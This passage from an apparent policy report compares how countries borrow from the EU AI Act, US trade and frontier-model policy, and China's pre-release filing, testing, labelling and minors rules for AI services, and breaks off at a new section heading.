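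The bill goes further than the EU in some respects. It would make developers pay Brazilian rights holders for using their work in training, and *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) still described this plan as part of the bill in November 2026. The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, but Gomes's text exempts AI built and used solely for national defence, so the ban might not restrict the armed forces.

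The full Senate approved the bill in December 2024, and it has been in the Chamber of Deputies since. In December 2025 the president sent Congress a companion bill to set up the system of regulators, according to the Brazilian bar institute's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (IAB, 2026). Six months later the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still writing their version and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026). On October 1 the bill was still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*, 2026).

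The deputies don't seem to object to EU models in general. On December 3, 2026, they passed a bill similar to the EU's Digital Markets Act despite resistance from large American technology companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). The difficulty is more with the AI bill itself, which affects employers, hospitals, police forces, publishers and software companies.

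### Colombia's Bill 025

Colombia's bill is more recent. The congressional caucus of the Historic Pact, then the governing party, introduced it shortly before the party left office in August 2026. It covers developers, providers and deployers (those who use an AI system in their work). For systems that could significantly affect people's rights, it requires risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, with penalties for those who don't comply.

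In *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act* (2026), Daniel Arias Rivera accepts the aims of Colombia's AI bill but calls the result "regulatory mimicry". One of his two main objections is that Colombia lacks the trained officials, budget and technical infrastructure to check the assessments the bill would require, a problem that many copied privacy laws also have.

His second objection concerns who controls the technology. The EU makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for its documentation and risk management, while the deployer is mainly responsible for how it uses the system. In Colombia, the deployer will often be a small local company, and the provider will be abroad. Suppose a clinic in Medellín uses an American model to decide which patients to see first. The clinic can keep a doctor in charge of the decisions, but it can't describe training data it has never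 seen. If Colombia can't make the American company supply that information, the duties will fall mostly on the clinic. The EU has the same problem in principle, but providers have more reason to cooperate with it because they could otherwise lose the European market.

Arias Rivera also worries about the powers of the science ministry, which would become the national AI authority. Article 5 would let it update the list of high-risk uses after a public consultation, and Article 7 would let it issue binding technical recommendations on a system's level of risk. The power to update the list is similar to the EU's approach, since the European Commission can also amend the EU's high-risk list, within limits that the Act sets.

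His article is an opinion piece, and nobody can yet know how Colombia would enforce the law. Bill 025 may not become law at all. The party behind it is now in opposition, and the Inter-Parliamentary Union lists several earlier Colombian bills to regulate AI generally, including one from 2025 with risk classes and new supervisory bodies.

### The Digital Omnibus and other legislatures

While these countries were debating their bills, the EU changed the law they were borrowing from. The Commission proposed an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, and it changes the timetable as follows:

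| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps, which create fake sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

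The Omnibus did not suspend the rest of the Act. In August 2026, the Act's transparency rules took effect and the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, as Buza and Vaithyanathan report. Buza and Taha (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in October the Commission was consulting on its enforcement procedures and Italy designated the national authorities that will apply the Act. Foreign governments will therefore be able to see how the EU supervises general-purpose models at least a year before they can judge its high-risk duties, although they have borrowed the high-risk duties more often.

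If other governments were waiting for results from Europe, some of them should have paused or softened their own bills in response. There is little sign of this:

- Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law in December 2025, three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, and kept the assessment of high-risk systems before use.
- Colombia's Historic Pact introduced its bill when the EU had already settled on a postponement.
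- Brazil delayed its vote, but the reasons that the Chamber's president gave were the unfinished text and the need for an agreement with the Senate.
- Canada's bill died ten months before the Commission made its proposal.

So far, elections, changes of government and domestic lobbying explain the delays in these countries better than the Omnibus does. No minister or rapporteur there appears to have cited the Omnibus as a reason for changing course. But legislators don't always give their reasons, and companies that oppose a bill can now point out that even the EU needed more time.

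### How far governments have copied the Act

CEPA argues that few countries are copying the Act. It found only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks, with Peru as an enthusiastic exception that lacks the means to enforce its rules. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan all prefer lighter or voluntary measures. CEPA's count is now out of date. It describes Canada's bill as still under discussion, but the bill had died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session in January 2025. That supports CEPA's argument, but Vietnam and Kazakhstan have since passed laws with European features.

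CEPA gives several reasons for the lack of interest in the Act. The Act combines product safety checks, tests of fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one statute, which Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin calls a "patchwork". It also makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything. Most governments agree that people need privacy, but many expect AI to do more good than harm. Brookings also forecast in 2022 that the Act would have a limited effect abroad.

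Another reason, given in Almada and Radu's article, is that the Act's form is peculiar to the EU. The EU can legislate only where its members have given it the power, and protecting fundamental rights is not a sufficient basis on its own. It therefore based the Act largely on its power to create a single market, and drew on decades of experience with product safety law. The system depends on bodies that check products, authorities that can remove them from sale, and organisations that write common standards. A country such as Chile can legislate on rights directly, so it doesn't need to regulate a hiring algorithm through product safety law, and it lacks the EU's network of institutions for doing so.

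Latin America does follow the EU, according to an article the International Bar Association published in June 2026. José Luis Ambrosy, a lawyer in Santiago and an officer of the association's Latin American forum, describes a regional agenda of general laws that sort AI by risk and emphasise fundamental rights. His colleague Patricia Silberman says the region's privacy and cybersecurity rules are already closer to the EU's than to US rules. Officials trained in European-style privacy law may therefore see a European-style AI law as the natural next step.

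Peru's law and the Chilean and Brazilian bills clearly support Ambrosy's argument. El Salvador's 2025 law supports it much less, because it mainly promotes AI and sets up an agency to do so. Ambrosy notes that Chile's bill combines stricter duties for high-risk uses with help for small companies and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under temporarily relaxed rules. The EU Act also has sandboxes, but British financial regulators had made them popular years earlier, so their inclusion in Chile's bill is weak evidence that Chile took the idea from the EU.

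The two sides disagree more about what counts as copying than about the facts. CEPA is right that almost no country has copied the EU if copying means reproducing its system of checks and large fines. Under a looser definition, many countries have copied it, including South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru, because they sort AI by risk and put heavier duties on sensitive uses.

The parts of the Act that governments leave out matter more for forecasting than the parts they copy. They have readily taken the idea of risk levels and some of the banned uses, which are easy to write into law and defend in public. They have mostly left out large fines and duties for general-purpose models, which would heavily burden foreign technology companies. Fear of American retaliation may be one reason, and another is that a small country has little power over a developer that can withdraw its product.

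Ministers' statements can show an intention to borrow even when no law follows. In 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the Canadian minister responsible for the AI bill, told a parliamentary committee that the government would bring the bill closer to the EU Act and add duties for general-purpose systems. The next government chose a lighter approach. In October 2026 Canada and the EU issued a joint statement on AI safety and governance, according to Buza and Taha, but it commits Canada to much less than the bill would have.

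### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A country can also adopt European ideas about AI by joining a treaty. The Council of Europe, which produced the data protection treaty Convention 108, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland.

The convention requires countries to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, and to give people a remedy when AI violates their rights. They must also consider whether they need to ban some uses. But the convention doesn't specify which uses, and it sets no fines and no duties that apply before an AI system is sold. Each country decides whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or to address the risks from those companies' AI in other ways.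 A government could therefore ratify the convention without adopting any of the five EU markers.

Almada and Radu feared a different outcome. Writing before the final text of either the convention or the Act, they argued that the EU was trying to turn the convention into a vehicle for the Act's approach. They expected this to spread the Act's weaknesses and so undermine the values that the EU wanted to promote. Their argument runs as follows:

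1. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an injury that costs €1 million, the risk is €1,000 per machine.
2. Many violations of rights don't fit this formula. Nobody can put a convincing price on an unfair trial, and a practice that harms each person only slightly may do great damage when thousands of organisations adopt it.
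3. The Act states many of its requirements in abstract terms, so companies and private standards bodies decide what protecting a right means in practice.
4. Countries that copy the Act copy these weaknesses too.
5. Once many countries have the same rules, the EU will find it harder to correct them through a treaty.

The fourth step is the least secure, because a country can copy the Act's structure and add stronger rights, as Brazil's bill does. The bill provides rights to an explanation and a human review for high-risk systems, and rights to privacy and non-discrimination at every level of risk. The final convention is also a statement of principles rather than a product safety law in treaty form, so the outcome that Almada and Radu feared has not really happened.

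The convention may still reduce the Act's influence, because it gives governments a respectable European alternative with far fewer obligations. Switzerland is using it this way. Swiss ministers can truthfully say that the country shares Europe's values on AI, while Swiss companies won't have to meet the EU's high-risk requirements unless they sell in the EU.

### Technical standards

Technical standards may spread the details of the Act more widely than legislation does. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure, for example, but it doesn't specify the tests. At the Commission's request, European standards organisations are writing standards that specify them. A company that follows the approved standards can presume it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act.

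These standards could reach a country such as Vietnam in three steps. European experts first propose their text to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national standards bodies vote on it. If ISO adopts the text, Vietnam can refer to it in its own rules for assessing high-risk systems. World Trade Organization rules encourage this by directing governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. Vietnamese companies would then follow a requirement that began in Brussels, even though Vietnam's legislators had not copied the EU Act.

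The same process can weaken the European content. Almada and Radu point out that private bodies write the standards, in technical language and with little public participation. They doubt that such bodies should decide what fundamental rights require. Experts writing international standards also have to satisfy countries and companies that don't share the EU's aims. ISO's existing standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, deals mainly with how an organisation runs its AI work and manages the risks. A company could be certified under it and still fall short of the EU's requirements for a particular product.

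Other countries can also influence European standards, because American and Chinese experts help write ISO standards, which European organisations often adopt as their own. Under Brazil's bill, regulators would have to encourage internationally recognised standards and certificates, with no preference for European ones. If American or Chinese companies produced the leading standard for testing chatbots, Brazil could end up using it under a law modelled on the EU's.

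## How the United States spreads its approach to AI

The White House wants other countries to regulate AI lightly, and it promotes this through trade agreements, joint statements and tariff threats. Most governments that borrowed from the EU AI Act left out its large fines and its duties for general-purpose models, possibly because they feared American retaliation. At the state level, however, California, New York and Illinois have passed rules for frontier developers that other countries could copy.

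### Trade agreements that leave out AI

By August 2026 the Trump administration had concluded ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, an association of technology companies, sorts their digital clauses under headings that include platform regulation, data transfers, taxes and source code, but has no heading for AI rules.

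All ten agreements bar discrimination against American digital services in some form, which is the closest they come to an AI clause. Under the agreement the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025, Malaysia must not "discriminate against U.S. digital services" or against American products delivered online. A footnote adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest". *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) found no such footnote in the other eight agreements it examined, but doubts that the footnote makes much difference. It also points out that the agreements don't define discrimination, so it is unclear whether a law must target American companies on purpose to count as discriminatory, or whether hurting them most is enough.

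Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill applies to both Malaysian and foreign systems, so it doesn't openly discriminate. But if parliament added requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and every such model on sale in Malaysia was American, Washington could argue that the requirements fell only on American companies. Malaysia could reply that the agreement's clause on digital taxes forbids discrimination "in law or in fact", while its clause on digital services lacks those words.

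Two other clauses would restrict an EU-style law more directly. Malaysia cannot require American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business, so a law that made them submit code before every launch would probably break the agreement. A regulator could still demand code for a specific investigation, such as an inquiry into an accident. Malaysia must also admit American goods that meet US or international standards "without additional conformity assessment requirements". If it copied the EU's pre-sale checks on AI in medical devices, it might have to exempt American devices. This clause covers only goods, so it wouldn't help an American company that sells a hiring tool online.

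The agreement requires much more on export controls. Malaysia must "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and make sure its companies don't undermine them. American controls cover advanced AI chips, so this clause would bring one of the American marker provisions into Malaysian practice. It is the clearest case of a trade partner agreeing to follow an American AI rule.

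The legal status of these promises is uncertain. Each agreement enters into force only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other, and it is unclear how many agreements have reached that point. The agreements with Bangladesh, Guatemala and Taiwan let the United States bring back its "reciprocal" tariffs if the partner signs a digital trade agreement with a country Washington objects to, which mainly means China. The Supreme Court has since struck down those tariffs, but the United States can still impose tariffs under other laws, and most of the agreements expressly preserve that right.

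The agreement hasn't stopped Malaysia from drafting an AI law so far. Its National AI Office published the consultation paper nine months after the signing, and the paper proposes a broader law than any US federal AI law. The US government may still object when the bill reaches parliament in 2027.

### Pledges that mention AI but don't bind anyone

The American texts that do address AI regulation are mostly statements of intent. In October 2025 Japan and the United States signed a *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, declaring that they intend to promote "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". The memorandum expressly creates no legally binding obligations, and either side can withdraw. South Korea signed a similar deal the same week. According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), one aim was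 to "align regulatory and standards approaches".

India went a little further in February 2026, when it and the United States issued a joint statement in which they rejected the "paralysis of fear" about AI and pledged to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Eight months later, India's IT minister said that AI's risks warranted a law.

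The pledge with the most signatories is the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June 2026. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports that 35 countries and regions signed it at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. The signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment", and a government could sign that in good faith while preparing a law on high-risk systems. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, which is stronger than the text, since it never mentions strict regulation.

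| Text | Operative words | Legal standing | Mentions AI policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's trade agreement, October 2025 | Refrain from measures that "discriminate" against US digital services | Binding once in force | No |
| South Korea's trade and investment deal, November 2025 | US companies "do not face unnecessary barriers" in digital rules | Political commitment | No |
| Japan's technology memorandum, October 2025 | "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks" | Expressly not binding | Yes |
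| Joint statement by 35 governments, June 2026 | "pro-growth regulatory environment" | Statement of aims | Yes |

Membership in Pax Silica is also poor evidence of regulatory restraint. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports 22 signatories, including Kazakhstan, which has an AI law with several EU features, and Chile, which is debating one. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the EU had also joined, which it did without giving up the AI Act. But Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed the group, told the Financial Times that it would shape an alternative to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report (2026).

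Some of the partners that do regulate AI lightly chose to before they signed anything with the United States. Japan's AI Promotion Act was fully in force nearly two months before the memorandum. The Swiss government announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't copy the EU AI Act, nine months before the framework deal in which Switzerland promised not to discriminate against American digital services. KPMG's *Trade agreement frameworks include commitments to refrain from discrimination* (2025) lists this deal among several. American diplomacy may make it harder for these governments to change course, but it doesn't explain their original choice.

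### Threats over digital rules

Since the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration has relied more on Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the president impose tariffs and other penalties on countries whose trade practices an investigation finds "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains. In July 2026 the administration used it to impose tariffs on 60 economies over goods made with forced labour, which replaced a temporary worldwide tariff of 10%. A country's digital rules can also lead to an investigation, and the threats came quickly in 2026:

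- In April, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress that he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times (2026).
- In June, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- On July 21, 25 members of Congress asked him to act against the EU's technology rules, as reported by Foo (2026), in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*.
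- On July 24, a day after the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026).

These disputes were mainly about taxes, competition rules and fines for large platforms, but AI laws could be next. The Trade Representative's office has already named the French AI developer Mistral among the European companies that could face retaliation, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the United States to threaten a Section 301 case against the Digital Markets Act, partly because other countries are copying it. The same argument would apply to any EU law that burdens American companies and is copied elsewhere.

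Threats have sometimes worked. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In the trade agreements, Malaysia also promised to stop making American cloud providers and social media platforms pay 6% of their local revenue into a domestic fund, and Cambodia promised not to introduce digital competition rules that "unreasonably" restrict American commerce. But other governments have held out. South Korea's trade minister spent four days in Washington in July 2026 explaining that his country's digital policies don't discriminate, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. Brazil's deputies passed their bill on large platforms in December.

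There is no well-documented case of a foreign government dropping or softening an AI bill because of American pressure. Canada's AI bill died two weeks before Trump returned to office, and Brazilian leaders gave domestic reasons for delaying theirs. The closest case is the EU's Digital Omnibus, which came after American officials and companies had pressed for a softer AI Act. But dozens of European companies had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards weren't ready, so American pressure may not have been decisive.

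This doesn't prove that the pressure has no effect. A minister who gives in to a foreign threat has good reason to explain the decision some other way, and a bill that nobody dares to introduce leaves no record. Still, it is hard to demand that a country hold back from regulating. When American negotiators wanted protection for drug test data, they could ask for a specific rule and check that it had passed. A promise to be "pro-innovation" doesn't commit a partner to any definite rule, so Washington has little to enforce.

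### Selling American AI abroad

The administration also hopes to influence other countries by selling them American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI packages. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications. The government can support those it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Japan's memorandum and the joint statement of June 2026 both include plans to export AI stacks with partners.

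Buying such a package may make a government warier of passing laws that could drive the supplier away, even though it doesn't oblige the country to adopt an American law. Suppose a health ministry runs its appointment system and patient records on one American company's models. If the company warns that a proposed law would force it to withdraw, the ministry has to weigh the law's benefits against the cost of rebuilding its systems. A country with several suppliers could take the warning less seriously. The programme is too new for anyone to know how often this will happen.

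The packages may also spread the effects of American rules that the White House didn't want. A frontier developer has to comply with California's law wherever its customers are. If the law makes the developer test a model more carefully, a buyer in Indonesia gets the better-tested model too.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three states have passed laws aimed at the companies that train the most capable models. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes the laws as apparently coordinated on purpose, with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. All three mainly concern catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, and don't regulate ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring.

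| Law | Signed | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Large frontier developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar duties, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a dedicated oversight office |
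| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Similar duties, plus audits of safety practices by an independent third party |

The Illinois audit requirement is the largest addition. Under California's law, a developer mostly describes its own precautions, and outsiders have limited means of checking what it says. An auditor can ask for the test results and compare them with what the company published. No other American jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

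The paper argues that the three laws bring American regulation closer to the EU AI Act, and predicts that developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the GDPR. The comparison with the GDPR is weak, because most of the American websites that Frankenreiter studied did not give Americans the rights they gave Europeans. But the prediction is more plausible for frontier models. Readers in every country can see a published safety plan, and an audit of how a company trains and tests its models will usually cover the same models it sells abroad.

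A foreign government can therefore get part of the benefit of SB 53 without passing a law, because its officials can read the plans that California makes companies publish. It would need its own law to receive incident reports directly or to fine a developer that broke its promises. Access to the published plans may explain why no foreign legislature has clearly copied SB 53 yet. A South Korean decree in force since January 2026 sets the same computing threshold as SB 53, but its drafters could have taken the number from the 2023 American executive order.

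### How rarely states copy one another

Three similar state AI laws are notable because American states rarely copy one another's AI legislation. State legislatures introduced about 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, compared more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that copying between states was rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state was common. Legislators often reintroduce bills that failed the year before, which would explain the repetition within states.

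A second study, *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), looked for the influence of interest groups. The study, a project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, compared 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between January 2023 and April 2025 with three model bills, which are templates that outside groups write for legislators to adapt. One reportedly came from the software company Workday, one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and one from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

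The method works sentence by sentence. A program counts the characters it would have to delete and insert to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (deletions + insertions) / (combined length of the two sentences)

If turning one 100-character sentence into another takes 20 deletions and 20 insertions, their similarity is 1 − 40/200, or 80%. The program also looks for the best-matching part of a longer sentence, so it can detect copied text even when a clause has been added. Pham and colleagues ignored sentences shorter than ten words and called a bill "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences reached 80%.

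Few bills passed this test. The Lawyers' Committee's template matched 12 bills, about 0.7% of the sample, and ALEC's matched four, according to the team's summary, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026). Workday's template matched only state bills, mostly in 2024. The number of matches fell in early 2025 after press coverage of the company's role. The program found one match, in Oklahoma, that journalists had missed.

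The two studies are consistent, but the ACLU's says less about whether states copy each other. It compared bills only with three templates, so it would have missed a law that ten states had copied from California. Also, roughly 30% of the bills dealt with task forces, which need little shared text. Both studies count bills, most of which never pass, and neither covers 2026. In January of that year, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) described many more substantive bills, with several competing approaches to subjects such as transparency and algorithmic pricing.

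The three frontier laws seem to be an exception. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had enacted SB 53. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, she and legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and she described it as building on that framework. Illinois then kept the main provisions the two laws shared and added audits. The three laws are therefore similar in their main duties as well as their definitions.

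The interests of companies and states explain New York's decision to match California's SB 53 better than proven results do, since the law didn't take effect until January 2026. The few companies these laws cover would rather follow one set of duties than three. A state whose law resembles California's can also expect less resistance from those companies and can better answer the charge that states are creating a patchwork of rules. A foreign government has less reason to match California because it isn't trying to fend off a federal ban on state laws.

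### The White House, the states and Congress

The federal government has tried to stop the states from making these rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order that threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. Texas's main AI law can't be an example, because the governor signed it six months before the order. But even if the center is right only about Colorado, this is better evidence of pressure softening an AI law than any foreign example. The White House has more control over a state's federal funding than over a foreign country's trade.

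The administration's policy has also become less hands-off. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

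A foreign minister who cites the United States as a reason not to regulate is therefore relying on a policy that has partly changed. The new policy is also hard to copy because outsiders can't see how its AI testing framework works, as The Information reported in November (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Congress could give other countries a clearer text to borrow from. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the states' approach federal and overridden other state AI laws. It would also have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, license independent organisations to audit large developers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers this stricter than the EU AI Act, which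 lets most makers of high-risk systems check their own products. The EU's duties for general-purpose models would be a fairer comparison, since the draft concerned frontier models rather than hiring tools or credit scores.

By December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative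 Greg Casar have separately proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. None of these bills is law, and they differ too much for a foreign drafter to guess safely which will become the American model.

### Control over access to models

The EU has power over foreign companies because they want European customers and it can keep their products out of Europe. The United States can also block exports of American products. Anthropic's withdrawal in June showed that the US government can use this power on models as well as chips, and can do so within days. The EU has no comparable power because few of the models that other countries depend on are European.

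Washington could offer access to leading models in return for changes to a country's AI laws. For a country whose banks and hospitals use those models, this would be a much larger reward than an EU adequacy decision. There is no public example of such an offer. The closest is in Malaysia's trade agreement, which lets the United States take Malaysia's cooperation on security "into account" when it administers export controls. That cooperation includes following American export controls, so this kind of deal seems more likely to spread those controls than light regulation or California's safety rules.

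Cutting off access to American models would also have drawbacks for the United States. A government that loses access can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of the best of these are Chinese. Each interruption also makes American AI harder to sell, because a buyer deciding whether to run its public services on an American package will remember that two leading models were unavailable for 19 days. The export programme depends on other countries trusting the supply, and threatening to cut it off weakens that trust.

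Foreign governments haven't clearly copied the American framework for testing models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute predates that framework. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2024 it tested an Anthropic model jointly with its American counterpart before release. Japan and South Korea have similar institutes, and their 2025 deals with the United States provide for cooperation with CAISI. Japan's memorandum covers measurement methods, industry standards and a better understanding of advanced models, but it doesn't give Japan a right to examine American models before release.

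Most countries would find it difficult to obtain a right to early access. American officials can ask for it because the leading developers are in the United States and the government can restrict their exports. Malaysia could write the same 30-day period into its law, but a developer that didn't want to comply could launch there later or not at all. A smaller country may get more from an agreement to share the results of American or British tests than from its own version of the rule.

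## Which Chinese AI rules other countries have taken up

In China, a company must let regulators test a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the public, and they can keep it offline until its answers satisfy them. American officials have no such legal authority and arrange early access to new models company by company. Most governments lack the staff and the control over the internet to run a system like China's. Labels for AI-generated content and limits on children's use are easier to copy, so Chinese influence is more likely to appear in those rules.

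### Filing and testing before release

China has two procedures called "filing". The older one began in March 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must send the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) a description of the algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Bit Wise calls this largely a formality in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

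The second procedure is much stricter. The 2023 measures on generative AI only repeat the duties to assess security and file the algorithm, but regulators built a separate system of testing on them. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor, pieced it together from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024:

1. The company files its algorithm in the ordinary way.
2. If the product is for the public, the company also submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for annotating data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
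3. It gives the provincial regulator test accounts, so that officials or outside agencies can try the model.
4. If they don't like the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again.
5. The CAC publishes the names of the services that pass.

To pass under a 2024 technical standard, a model had to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 questions. It also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, including some about China's history and political system. A developer therefore couldn't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The introduction to *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the later national standard by Georgetown University's CSET, expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies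 release new models.

Scholars disagree about whether this process is registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted in Bit Wise, says lawyers have observed that many companies now merely register their assessments. Matt Sheehan, also quoted there, says officials treat the process more like a licence because they withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The interviews support Sheehan's view. Officials never need to formally reject a product because they can keep asking for changes.

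By August 2024, 190 models had completed the procedure. By October 31, 2026, the total was 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The average over that period was about 41 a month, rising to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Another 955 apps that use a filed model had gone through a simpler local registration. The CAC doesn't publish failures, so the increase could come from easier tests, more applicants or both.

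Foreign companies comply too. Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Apple's compliance gives it access to the Chinese market but is unlikely to spread Chinese rules to its customers in Brazil, because content filters are easy to limit to one country.

### Content, labels and minors

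The 2023 measures hold a provider responsible for what its system generates, as if it had produced the content itself. If a user gets a chatbot to write banned political satire, the provider can't use the user's request as a defense. It has to stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. Regulators also run campaigns against services already online. In the first phase of one campaign, they dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

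Separate labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels that users can see or hear and hidden ones in a file's metadata. If a user downloads an AI-generated picture, the file must carry a visible label, and app stores must check an app's labelling materials before they list it, as Loeb & Loeb (2025) explain. Social media platforms have to grade what people upload:

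- If the metadata identifies a picture as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such.
- If only the uploader says so, the label is "possibly" AI-generated.
- If the platform detects signs of AI without either, the label is "suspected".

Companies have changed their products in response. Caixin Global (2025) reports that Zhipu AI's chatbot displays a notice and adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy.

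Since 2022, recommendation services have had to offer a mode for minors that limits content and time, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026). The newest rules cover AI companions and took effect on July 15, 2026. Just Security reports that providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent before offering other human-like services to children under 14. A special mode for minors must limit their time and alert guardians. Providers must also remind users of all ages to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

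### A general law without a date

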